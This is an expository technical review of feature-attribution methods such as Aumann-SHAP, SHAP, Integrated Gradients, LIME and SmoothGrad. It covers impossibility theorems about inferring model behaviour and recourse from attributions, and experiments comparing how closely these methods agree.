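A counterfactual shows which features to change, but not how much each change contributes to the new outcome. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) takes a counterfactual found by another method and divides the difference $f(c) - f(x)$ among the changed features. It first separates this difference into the effect of each feature on its own and the Harsanyi dividend, or pure interaction, of each group of features. This leaves open how to split each dividend among the features in its group.

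Ordinary Shapley values split the interaction effect equally among the features involved. Belahcen and Mussard credit the use of this approach for counterfactuals to a 2026 paper by Lu and Borgonovo. Aumann-SHAP instead divides each feature's change into $m$ small steps and treats every step as a player, the same construction that leads from SHAP to Integrated Gradients. With $m = 1$, this gives the equal split. Belahcen and Mussard prove that, for smooth models, the shares converge to those of Integrated Gradients as $m$ grows.

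Integrated Gradients is additive, so a feature's own effect plus its shares of all the dividends equals its Integrated Gradients attribution along the line from $x$ to $c$. Reversing the line changes only the signs, so the limit contains the same numbers, up to sign, as Integrated Gradients with the counterfactual as baseline. Aumann-SHAP adds the breakdown by group and a version with a finite number of steps.

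Belahcen and Mussard test the function $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$, with every feature moving from 0 to 1. As in the example in the box, the shares of $x_1$ and $x_2$ start at one half each and move towards $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ as $m$ increases. They report 0.333 for $x_1$ at $m = 50$, where the exact value is about 0.337.

They call $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac23$ the ground truth and describe the equal split as permanently biased. But these values are the Integrated Gradients result, so the test confirms the convergence theorem without showing that one division is more correct. The function they use to introduce the problem, $x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2 + 1$, is multilinear, and Aumann-SHAP splits its interaction equally for every $m$.

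The amount of computation depends on how many features interact. With $m$ steps per feature, a group of $k$ features requires the model's outputs at $(m+1)^k$ grid points, which is 1,331 for three features and ten steps. This number stays manageable when the counterfactual changes few features, and the paper uses random sampling for larger groups.

The convergence theorem excludes decision trees. But if the line from $x$ to $c$ crosses a tree's split thresholds one at a time, then in the limit each jump in the output is attributed to the feature whose threshold the line crosses there, because with many small steps nearly every order of steps crosses the thresholds in the same sequence.

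On German credit data, Belahcen and Mussard compared Aumann-SHAP with the equal split for 138 refused applicants and their counterfactuals. The two methods ranked the features differently in 17 cases. In another example, an applicant's score rose by 0.657 after changes to four features. The equal split credited 0.333 of this rise to the checking account and 0.177 to credit history. With five steps per feature, these shares became 0.439 and 0.093, and credit history fell from second place to third.

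Part of that shift comes from the interaction between the two features. The equal split assigns 0.066 of it to each feature, while Aumann-SHAP assigns 0.114 to one and 0.018 to the other. The paper says the counterfactual flips both features, and a yes-or-no feature has no halfway value. For categorical features, Belahcen and Mussard propose mixing the model's outputs at the two endpoints. Doing this for both features makes their interaction grow in proportion to the product of the two moves, so every $m$ gives an equal split. The unequal shares therefore imply that at least one feature took intermediate values, which no applicant would have if both are yes-or-no features.

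A medical example compares a patient without heart disease with one who has it. Cholesterol and two other measurements have a joint interaction effect of 0.0103 on the model's output. The equal split gives cholesterol $0.0034$ of this, and Aumann-SHAP gives it $-0.0044$. Belahcen and Mussard warn that the equal split could misdirect treatment. But the negative share covers only the three-way interaction, and cholesterol's own effect and pairwise interactions could outweigh it. Even cholesterol's total attribution would describe the model's output, not the effect of lowering a patient's cholesterol.

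They also turned an image of a handwritten 1 into a 7 by replacing pixels in order of their attributions. The classifier's probability for 7 reached 0.5 after four pixels with Aumann-SHAP and five with the equal split. When they instead replaced pixels in order of brightness difference, largest first, it took 14. Both Shapley-based orders reached 0.9 after six pixels. On this single pair of images, then, almost all of the gain came from using Shapley values rather than from the finer steps.

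## Proofs of what attributions cannot say about changed inputs

When a model is complex, an attribution does not reliably forecast how the output would change with the input, though people often read it that way. A loan applicant who sees a large positive attribution for income cannot safely conclude that a higher income would raise the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot reliably show even whether such a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) considers attributions of every kind. It proves that for any method whose attributions change continuously with the input, there are models for which the method fails to direct someone towards a change that would help.

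### A test that uses only the attribution

Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who knows which class of models $f$ belongs to and sees its attribution $\phi(f)$ at an input $x$. The user wants to know how the output behaves when feature $j$ moves by up to $r$ from its value in $x$. They treat this question as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature and the alternative that it falls. The user applies a rule $h$ that maps the attribution to a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

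If $\mathcal{F}_0$ contains the models that satisfy the null hypothesis and $\mathcal{F}_1$ those that satisfy the alternative, the rule's quality depends on two numbers:

$$\text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\bigl(1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity and sensitivity are each the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $p$ gets a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which sum to 1. By the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear attribution method can make the sum exceed 1.

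"Linear" here means only that, when a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP with a single baseline or marginal sampling has this property, as does Integrated Gradients.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie outside the interval the user is asking about or, if it is a distribution, must put some probability outside that interval. Second, the model class must contain models that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second assumption when the two behaviours are piecewise linear.

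### Two models with the same attributions

Consider the models

$$f_A = x_1 + x_2, \qquad f_B = 3x_1 - 4\max(0,\ x_1 - 1) + x_2$$

at the input $(2,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. Both output 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Completeness and linearity require each feature's attribution to equal the change in its own term, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give $(2,1)$ for both models. But when $x_1$ is above 1, $f_B$ equals $4 - x_1 + x_2$. Raising $x_1$ slightly from 2 therefore raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$.

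Any rule that uses only the attributions must reject "rising" with the same probability $p$ for both models, so it is right about $f_A$ with probability $1-p$ and about $f_B$ with probability $p$. Knowing the outputs at the input and the baseline would not help, because those match too.

The general proof works the same way. If $g$ is the model's term for feature 1, the attribution is $g(2) - g(0)$. Because 0 lies outside the interval around 2, one can choose $g(0)$ to produce any attribution, whatever $g$ does near 2. If there is a distribution of baselines, one adjusts the slope of $g$ outside the interval until the average output has the required value.

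These counterexamples are all additive models, for which Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP give the same attributions, so choosing one method over the other cannot solve the problem. The failure also occurs at the input being explained, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem only guarantees a poor fit in some other neighbourhood.

SmoothGrad falls outside the theorem because it is not complete and uses no distant baseline. For $f_A$ it gives $x_1$ the value 1. For $f_B$ it gives

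$$-1 + 4\,\Phi(-1/\sigma),$$

with $\Phi$ again the standard normal distribution function. At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is about $-0.91$, so SmoothGrad distinguishes the models correctly. Once $\sigma$ exceeds about 1.5, the value for $f_B$ becomes positive, because too many samples land where $f_B$ is rising.

LIME is exempt from the theorem only in the form that Bilodeau and colleagues define. They fit a linear function to the model's outputs under normally distributed noise, with a ridge penalty and no intercept. This method is closer to C-LIME than to standard LIME. A version of LIME that switches features between their input and baseline values gets the same four outputs from $f_A$ and $f_B$, so it cannot distinguish them.

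### How often the inference fails

The theorem concerns worst-case models, which may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analyse an average case, the models $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They claim that if the average of $X^n$ over the baselines $X$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the sign of a complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope there with probability between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac12$.

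The proof also uses an unstated condition, that the baselines average to 0. For $n = 2$ and baselines of $-0.8$ and $0.8$ with equal probability, the signs differ about 31 per cent of the time. A single baseline of $0.8$ gives the same average of $X^2$, but the signs then differ only about 2 per cent of the time.

Their experiments used five tabular and three image data sets, with ten trained networks for each and 20 test inputs. One task was to infer whether increasing a feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it. The other was to identify features to which the output was unusually sensitive. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs.

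SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and the version of LIME tested did much better on some of the tabular tasks. Integrated Gradients usually did worse with a baseline of average feature values than with one of minimum values, but a user could not know this in advance.

On images, all the methods performed close to random guessing. Each feature was a single pixel, and much smaller changes sometimes left the computed output unchanged. Part of the failure on images may therefore come from testing single pixels, which barely affect these networks.

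Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model at changed inputs. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least 0.01 as the feature rises by up to 0.05. Splitting that range into three equal parts and querying the model at the midpoint of each will always reveal such an effect, because every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a query and the output can't change by 0.01 over that distance.

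The number of queries needed for a group of features grows exponentially with the size of the group. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a comparable effect of a ten-pixel watermark with a sensitivity above 90 per cent.

### Recourse and continuity

Fokkema and colleagues ask less of an attribution than a correct forecast for every feature. Suppose a person can change their input by at most a distance $\rho$. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever some reachable input $y$ would give the person what they want,

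$$\phi(x) = \alpha(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some such } y.$$

The attribution only has to point towards one successful change, and its length doesn't matter. If no reachable change succeeds, it may be anything.

The second requirement is that $\phi$ be continuous in $x$, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations. Sarpong and Commey note that this condition is weaker than Lipschitz stability. By the theorem, for every $\rho > 0$ and every goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The only other restriction on the goal is that some change of output achieves it for a person who has not already achieved it.

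To see why, take $f(x) = x^2$ with acceptance when $|x|$ exceeds 1, and let people move by at most 1.5. An unaccepted person at $-0.5$ or below can succeed only by moving left, since a move to the right reaches at most 1. By symmetry, an unaccepted person at $0.5$ or above can succeed only by moving right, and anyone in between can succeed by moving either way. An attribution that points toward success must be negative at $-0.5$ and positive at $0.5$, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, it gives the person no direction, even though both directions work.

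| Method | $x = -0.8$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and C-LIME | $-1.6$ | $0$ | $1.6$ |
| Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP, baseline 0 | $0.64$ | $0$ | $0.64$ |
| Change to the edge of the nearest accepted region | $-0.2$ | $-1$ or $1$ | $0.2$ |

SmoothGrad equals $2x$ for every noise width, so it is zero at $x = 0$. The counterfactual always gives a direction that works, but this direction jumps from $-1$ to $1$ as $x$ passes 0.

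Integrated Gradients and baseline SHAP do worse than continuity alone requires. Both give the attribution $x^2$, which is positive on both sides of 0. A person at $-0.8$ who followed its sign would move right and reach at most 0.7, which is still rejected. The same happens to everyone from $-1$ to $-0.5$. Dividing the attribution by $x - 0$, the signed difference between input and baseline, gives $x$, which has the right sign everywhere except at 0.

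### The cost of robustness

Agarwal and colleagues presented the Lipschitz bound as a strength of SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Fokkema and colleagues proved that a method with that guarantee cannot provide recourse for every model. The model in their proof has a flat valley with a straight slope on each side, so it is Lipschitz, and SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree on it. Both give zero at the centre of the valley by symmetry, even though moving in either direction would achieve recourse.

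In the $x^2$ example, SmoothGrad fails only at 0. With a finite number of samples, its attribution there is almost never exactly zero, so in practice even the person at 0 would get a direction, and either direction works. But because the noise is redrawn each time, two people at 0 could get opposite advice, which is the inconsistency that robustness was meant to prevent.

Fokkema and colleagues show a similar failure on images. Their classifier accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in average brightness, and its score is the square of that difference. For a rejected picture in which the two averages are equal, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are zero for every pixel. SHAP gives every pixel the same tiny negative value, and LIME, with the person and the background as its two regions, gives every pixel the same positive value. A user could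 not tell from any of these maps that lightening one region and darkening the other would raise the score.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that attributions based on removing features, such as SHAP, are also robust (Lipschitz continuous) under conditions on the model and the method of removal. When those conditions hold, the earlier theorem limits these methods too.

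### Replies to the recourse theorem

Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up robustness than recourse. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also warns that common robustness measures may unfairly penalise changes in attributions. In the $x^2$ example, the counterfactual's jump at 0 is accurate because the nearest accepted region changes there. Still, people just to either side of 0 get opposite advice.

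Both properties are possible for some models. If the accepted inputs form a convex set, each rejected person has a unique nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with $x$. This is the case if we reverse the rule in the example, so that the model accepts $|x| \le 1$. Both properties can also hold under the original rule if people can't move as far. If they can move by at most 1, nobody at 0 can reach an accepted input, and $2x$ points everyone else in a direction that works.

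Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for one feature. It must be possible to assign a direction that works to everyone who can succeed and is not already satisfied, so that the group told to lower the feature and the group told to raise it do not touch at any boundary. They extend the condition to people who can change any one of several features, but have no exact condition for changing several at once.

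They also suggest returning a set of attributions. In the example, people between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ would learn that both directions work, and everyone else who is rejected would learn of the one that does. The set still changes abruptly at $-0.5$ and $0.5$, where a second direction starts or stops working, but a small change in the input never replaces a person's only direction with the opposite one.

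One can also explain the model through a more abstract feature. For the profile pictures, the squared brightness difference is the score, so "increase the contrast" is correct advice for every rejected picture. This works only if someone can find a feature that is meaningful to the user and has a simple relationship to the model's output.

### Limits on curvature

Restricting the model class also weakens the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. They contrast SHAP with the gradient, which they say always detects local sensitivity in a small enough neighbourhood. But in their proof, they choose the neighbourhood after the model is given. For any neighbourhood fixed in advance, a differentiable model can be flat at the input and start to rise just inside the edge, so the gradient at the input does not detect the change.

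In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They start with all the models in a class that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if this reduces the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the set's functions can fit random labels.

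By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any bounded differentiable function, because changing a function in a tiny region around $x$ can give it the required gradient there without affecting its fit to data elsewhere. Limiting both the gradient's size and how quickly it changes makes the explanation informative, but limiting its size alone does not.

Under the same kind of limit, a complete attribution can sometimes determine the sign of a slope. In a one-feature model, the attribution equals the change in output from baseline to input. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit and the baseline is a distance $D$ from the input, the attribution differs from the slope at the input times (input minus baseline) by at most $\beta D^2/2$. An attribution larger than this in magnitude therefore determines the sign of the slope. When the gradient is used to predict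 the effect of changing the input by $r$, the error is at most $\beta r^2/2$. The gradient is better for small changes because $r$ is usually much smaller than $D$.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a version for several features. If an attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity and a stability condition, and gives zero to features the model ignores, each attribution equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus an error bounded by the model's curvature. They consider completeness and the rule about ignored features too restrictive and propose building attributions from simple indicator functions. In their two-feature example, a feature's attribution is the average output at its current value, which does not show what happens when that value changes.

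Günther and colleagues offer another remedy: accompany the gradient with a guarantee that it changes slowly near $x$. That guarantee makes the gradient informative for any model whose gradients have a known bound $G$. SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant cannot serve the same purpose. Smoothing gives the same constant to every model with that bound, so knowing it does not rule out any of them.

For SHAP, Günther and colleagues find that explanations are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points. In the proof for limited depth, the useful information is the model's average output, which can be calculated from the prediction and the SHAP values. An explanation can therefore be informative in this sense without helping an applicant decide what to change.

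### When a zero means that a feature has no effect

Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a 2021 study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. A criterion is either applied or dropped, so their theorem, which concerns continuous features, does not directly cover this case. Interactions can still make the interpretation wrong. For

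$$f = x_1 + 2x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, SHAP gives $x_1$ zero, although setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 2. Adding $x_1$ first raises the output by 1 and adding it second lowers it by 1, so the two effects cancel.

Checking SHAP values at more data points may not reveal how changing a feature affects the output. Suppose the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often, and changing $x_1$ alone at either point raises the output by 1. With marginal sampling, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is still zero at both points.

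*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

SHAP values from many inputs can establish whether a model ignores a feature on a particular set of inputs. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) consider every combination of the values that the features take separately in the data. They prove that the model ignores a feature on all these combinations if and only if the feature's SHAP value, with marginal sampling, is zero at all of them. In the example, these combinations include $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12$.

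They recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before running KernelSHAP, then averaging the absolute values of each feature's attributions. They prove that if a feature's average is small, removing the feature has little effect on the model's predictions over the shuffled data, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

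## Experiments on how closely attribution methods agree

Most of the equalities proved so far are exact only with unlimited samples. Experiments on trained models show how much two explanations differ after a realistic number of queries, and whether the difference changes which features rank first. The direct comparisons below date from 2021 and 2022, and most of the models they use are tiny by current standards.

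### SmoothGrad and C-LIME with finite samples

Agarwal and colleagues tested their equality on three data sets. The first has 1,000 simulated points with two numerical features. The second covers the finances of 10,503 Polish companies, some of which went bankrupt, and the third covers 12,330 visits to an online shop, some of which ended in a purchase. They dropped the categorical columns, which left 15 numerical features for the companies and 11 for the shop. On each data set they trained a neural network with ten units per hidden layer. The bankruptcy network has fewer than 300 parameters.

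For every test input, they computed both explanations using normal noise with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and summed the absolute differences across features (the L1 distance). The average distance over the test set fell as the number of perturbations grew. They report that about 100 perturbations were enough on all three data sets, far fewer than their bounds require. A proof had already established the equality, so the experiment mainly adds this sample size. They judged it from plotted averages, which can hide individual inputs near a steep boundary where the explanations need many more perturbations to converge.

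A hundred perturbations will not suffice for every model. Take the bowl-shaped function $f = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$. With $n$ samples and $n$ large, the variance of each coefficient is approximately

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{ for SmoothGrad} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(2d+8)\,\sigma^2}{n}\ \text{ for C-LIME}.$$

With 15 features, $\sigma = 1$ and 100 samples, the two explanations are typically about 2.5 apart in Euclidean distance. At the input $(1, \dots, 1)$ the gradient has length 7.7, so the gap is about a third of the explanation's length, even though both methods have the same limit.

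On the bankruptcy data, Agarwal and colleagues tried $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, $0.1$ and $1$, and the methods converged faster with less noise. Their bound for C-LIME predicts slower convergence as $\sigma$ approaches zero, which they attribute to its worst-case analysis. The bowl helps to explain the faster convergence. Both variances are proportional to $\sigma^2$ there, because a smooth function is nearly linear in a small neighbourhood.

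SmoothGrad also settled faster than C-LIME in a separate test of robustness. For each test input, the researchers drew ten neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature, then recorded the largest L1 distance between the input's explanation and a neighbour's. SmoothGrad's average distance levelled off at about 200 perturbations and ended closer to zero than C-LIME's. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad is more robust with a finite number of perturbations. For these networks the two methods have the same limit, so the gap between their curves must come from sampling. Each gradient SmoothGrad samples supplies $d$ numbers, while each C-LIME query supplies only one. On the bowl with 15 features, C-LIME needs 9.5 times as many samples as SmoothGrad for the same accuracy.

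Agarwal and colleagues found that convergence was slower for a less accurate model. They compared their bankruptcy network, which was 96 per cent accurate, with one that they stopped training early, at 86 per cent. A comparison of only two networks cannot establish whether lower accuracy itself slowed convergence.

The paper's description of its simulated data contains an error. It describes the two classes as normal clusters centred at $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$, with variance 1 in each feature. These clusters would overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be right only about 92 per cent of the time, yet the paper reports a test accuracy of 99.5 per cent. The error does not affect the comparison of the two methods, because the theorem applies however accurate the model is.

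### Two clusters of methods on tabular data

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* compares seven of the eight methods in its framework, omitting C-LIME. One of its data sets has 2,938 records of life expectancy in different countries, with 20 features such as health spending. The other has 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, with 24 features. For each data set, Han and colleagues trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units each. In each experiment, they explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

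They computed every explanation twice, once with Captum, an open-source library from Meta, and once by fitting the linear model that their framework prescribes, using 1,000 perturbations each time. The two versions of each method gave very similar explanations, which is a check on the software that a proof cannot provide.

Across methods, the explanations formed two clusters. The gradient and SmoothGrad resembled each other, and so did LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. The second cluster contains both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods. The difference between the clusters is the one between slopes and shares in the earlier model-recovery example. With a third feature added, so that $f = 2x_1 + 5x_2 - x_3$ at $(10, 1, 4)$ with a zero baseline, the two clusters give:

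| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad (slopes) | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| The other five methods (shares of the output) | 20 | 5 | −4 |

For a linear model, all methods in a cluster agree exactly, apart from sampling error and any penalty in LIME's regression. They need not agree for a nonlinear model, but the networks in this study may have been close to linear. On the credit data, the logistic regression had a test accuracy of 74 per cent and each network 75 per cent. On life expectancy, the networks' squared error was only about a sixth lower than the linear model's. Models with similar accuracy can still be different functions, but the clusters are nonetheless weak evidence about how the methods behave on strongly nonlinear models.

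A second experiment applied the model-recovery test to the regressions. The gradient and SmoothGrad passed, and the other five methods failed. For a linear model, this result follows from the algebra, so the experiment mainly confirms that the library implements the formulas correctly.

In the third experiment, Han and colleagues tested which method ranks features best. They changed the $k$ features that an explanation ranked highest, or the $k$ it ranked lowest, and measured how far the prediction moved. If the ranking is good, the prediction should move a lot when the top features change and only a little when the bottom ones do. When they set features to zero, the five methods that return shares did best. When they added normally distributed noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

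The same happens with the linear model above. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output by 20 and setting $x_2$ to zero changes it by 5, so this test favors a method that ranks $x_1$ first. Adding the same amount of noise to either input changes the output by 2 times the noise for $x_1$ and 5 times for $x_2$, so a test with noise favors a method that ranks $x_2$ first. Han and colleagues rightly warn that the type of perturbation in such a test determines which methods perform well.

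They present the result as illustrating their no-free-lunch theorem. However, they found the same pattern for linear regression, where the theorem imposes no limit because a single linear explanation fits every neighbourhood. In that case, the best-scoring method changes from one test to the other only because the tests favour different units.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients on photographs

Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with Integrated Gradients under closely matched conditions. Their starting point is a model that is linear in the pixels, with weight $\lambda_u$ for pixel $u$. If $x'$ is the image that LIME uses to fill in removed patches, the coefficient of a patch $J$ approaches

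$$\sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u\,(x_u - x'_u)$$

for every kernel width. This is also the sum of the patch's Integrated Gradients attributions with $x'$ as baseline. For a nonlinear network, they replaced each $\lambda_u$ by the average gradient between the photograph and $x'$. The formula then gives the summed Integrated Gradients as a prediction of LIME's output.

They tested this prediction on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, and 1,000 from ImageNet. They ran LIME with its default 1,000 samples and Integrated Gradients with 20 gradients per image. For each image, they listed the patches with the largest positive values under each method and compared the two lists using the Jaccard index.

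| Network | Layers | Accuracy | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | 1 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 8 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 12 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 88 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 121 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 159 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

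Two lists of five patches score 0.25 if they share two patches, 0.43 if they share three and 0.67 if they share four. The methods therefore typically shared about three of their top five patches on MobileNetV2.

For an image with 60 patches, Garreau and Mardaoui give chance levels of 0.05 for the top five and 0.06 for the top ten, though the second figure should be about 0.09. Both lists contain only positive patches, so a stricter comparison would assume that the two methods agree on which half of the 60 patches is positive and otherwise choose at random. Their top fives would then score about 0.10. All the networks in the table score well above that.

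Garreau and Mardaoui suggest that the overlap fell because the networks became more complex. The formula supports this, since the match is exact for a linear model and a deeper network can depart further from linearity between the photograph and the baseline. But other things changed along with complexity in their experiment. Accuracy rose with depth, and the ImageNet networks also had different architectures and took larger images. The number of parameters cannot explain the whole pattern, because on CIFAR-10 it fell from 1 million to 550,000 while the overlap fell from 0.81 to 0.71.

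The top-five score also depends on the number of patches. With 20 patches instead of 60, chance alone would give a score of about 0.15. Garreau and Mardaoui changed LIME's settings to get wider patches on the small CIFAR-10 images, so part of the drop between the two collections could be due to a different chance level.

Interactions between patches would lower the overlap even with unlimited samples. LIME's coefficients on images are close to Banzhaf values, which give little credit to patches that matter only in large groups. Suppose a network's output is

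$$z_1z_2z_3z_4 + 0.2\,z_5,$$

where each $z_j$ fades patch $j$ in from the baseline. Wide-kernel LIME gives each of the first four patches $\tfrac18$ and the fifth 0.2, so the fifth ranks first. Integrated Gradients gives the first four $\tfrac14$ each and the fifth 0.2, so the fifth ranks last. Squares and higher powers would add the differences that come from how each method splits a Taylor term.

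Sampling error can also reorder the patches. When LIME keeps each patch with probability $\tfrac12$, the standard error of a coefficient is about $2s/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $s$ is the typical distance between the model's outputs and the fitted linear function. For $s = 0.2$ and 1,000 samples, this is 0.013. If an output change of 1 were spread evenly over 60 patches, each patch's coefficient would be only about 0.017. A second run of LIME could therefore produce a different top five patches.

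Comparing two LIME runs on the same photographs would show how much of the mismatch is due to sampling. The low overlap between LIME runs in the GLIME experiments cannot replace this comparison, because those experiments used a kernel that makes LIME much less stable.

Garreau and Mardaoui compute Integrated Gradients with a sum that includes the gradient at the baseline but not the one at the photograph, which introduces a numerical error of its own. For the function $x_1x_2^2$ with the usual input and baseline, 20 steps of this sum give about $(0.309, 0.618)$ instead of $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$. Taking the gradient at the midpoint of each step would reduce the error to less than 0.001.

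Garreau and Mardaoui add that the values differed considerably even where the lists overlapped. When the lists did not match, the chosen patches were often close together. The overlap score therefore does not measure whether the methods agree on the size of an effect, and it counts a neighbouring patch as a complete miss. If a gradient takes about as much computation as a query, LIME needed about 50 times as much computation as Integrated Gradients in this test.

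### Disagreement in everyday use

People who apply these methods to their own models rarely match baselines, noise and units. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the resulting disagreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Han and colleagues summarise that study as finding that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction, and that practitioners, lacking a principled way to choose between them, rely on ad hoc rules such as personal preference. The two papers share authors, including Han.

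How much disagreement a study finds depends heavily on how it measures it. The slopes $(2, 5, -1)$ and the shares $(20, 5, -4)$ from the linear model score as follows, with features ranked by absolute value:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of the top two features in common | 100 per cent |
| Same feature ranked first | no |
| Signs in common | all three |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.5 |
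| L1 distance | 21 |
| Cosine distance (0 for the same direction, 1 for perpendicular) | 0.40 |

A person could report from this table either that the methods agree completely on the two most important features or that they disagree about the most important one. Changing the unit of one feature can also change several of these results. If $x_1$ were recorded in units ten times as large, its value would fall to 1 and its slope would rise to 20. Its share would stay at 20, but the L1 distance would fall from 21 to 3.

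Software defaults can cause disagreement even when two methods agree in theory. By default, LIME for images fills a removed patch with that patch's average colour, while users of Integrated Gradients often choose a black baseline. If a model adds up the brightness of all pixels, and a patch has 100 pixels that each have brightness 0.9, removing the patch in LIME doesn't change the output, so the patch's coefficient is 0. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline attributes 90 to the patch. With the same baseline, both methods would give the same answer.

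Galinkin's (2022) review, *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites research in which data scientists misused tools such as SHAP and relied on them too much. Galinkin takes the 2021 equality to suggest that, on average, distinguishing perturbation-based methods from gradient-based ones is not meaningful. But the equality covers only C-LIME and SmoothGrad with the same normal noise. Han and colleagues' clusters partly support Galinkin's conclusion, since Integrated Gradients resembled LIME and KernelSHAP more than it did SmoothGrad, though the methods still fell into two groups with different attributions.

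### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to set how strongly each patch influences the others. Two studies from 2026 apply several attribution methods to such models. Both score each method by how well it locates a known object or region, which does not measure whether the methods agree with one another.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested eleven image models, including two vision transformers. They trained or fine-tuned every model on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs, with three random seeds. The larger transformer has about 303 million parameters, roughly a million times as many as the bankruptcy network in the 2021 experiments. The images have masks marking the infected area, the collapsed lung or the animal.

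Cedro and Chlebus compared explanations from five attribution methods against these masks. In most statistical comparisons, explanations of deeper models or models with more parameters did not match the masks better, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. Some models predicted well even though their explanations had almost no precision in locating the marked region. Cedro and Chlebus note that accuracy alone may therefore not show whether a model relies on that region.

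Two methods can score equally on such a test and still give different explanations. If one puts all its positive attributions on a dog's head and the other puts all of them on its tail, both have perfect precision but share no positive pixels. The precision expected by chance also varies widely between datasets, since a map unrelated to the image would put about 30 per cent of its positive pixels inside the mask on the pet photographs, but only about 1.4 per cent on the collapsed-lung X-rays, where the masks are tiny.

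The five methods differ in what they can show. The gradient map displays only magnitudes, so it cannot be compared with Integrated Gradients on sign. Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their gradients, keeps only positive evidence and has a coarse resolution. Feature permutation shuffles blocks of 16 by 16 pixels between images and measures the change in the model's performance over a batch, so unlike the other methods, it does not explain a single prediction. For the transformers, Cedro and Chlebus had to apply Grad-CAM to a different kind of layer, because transformers lack the convolutional layer it normally uses.

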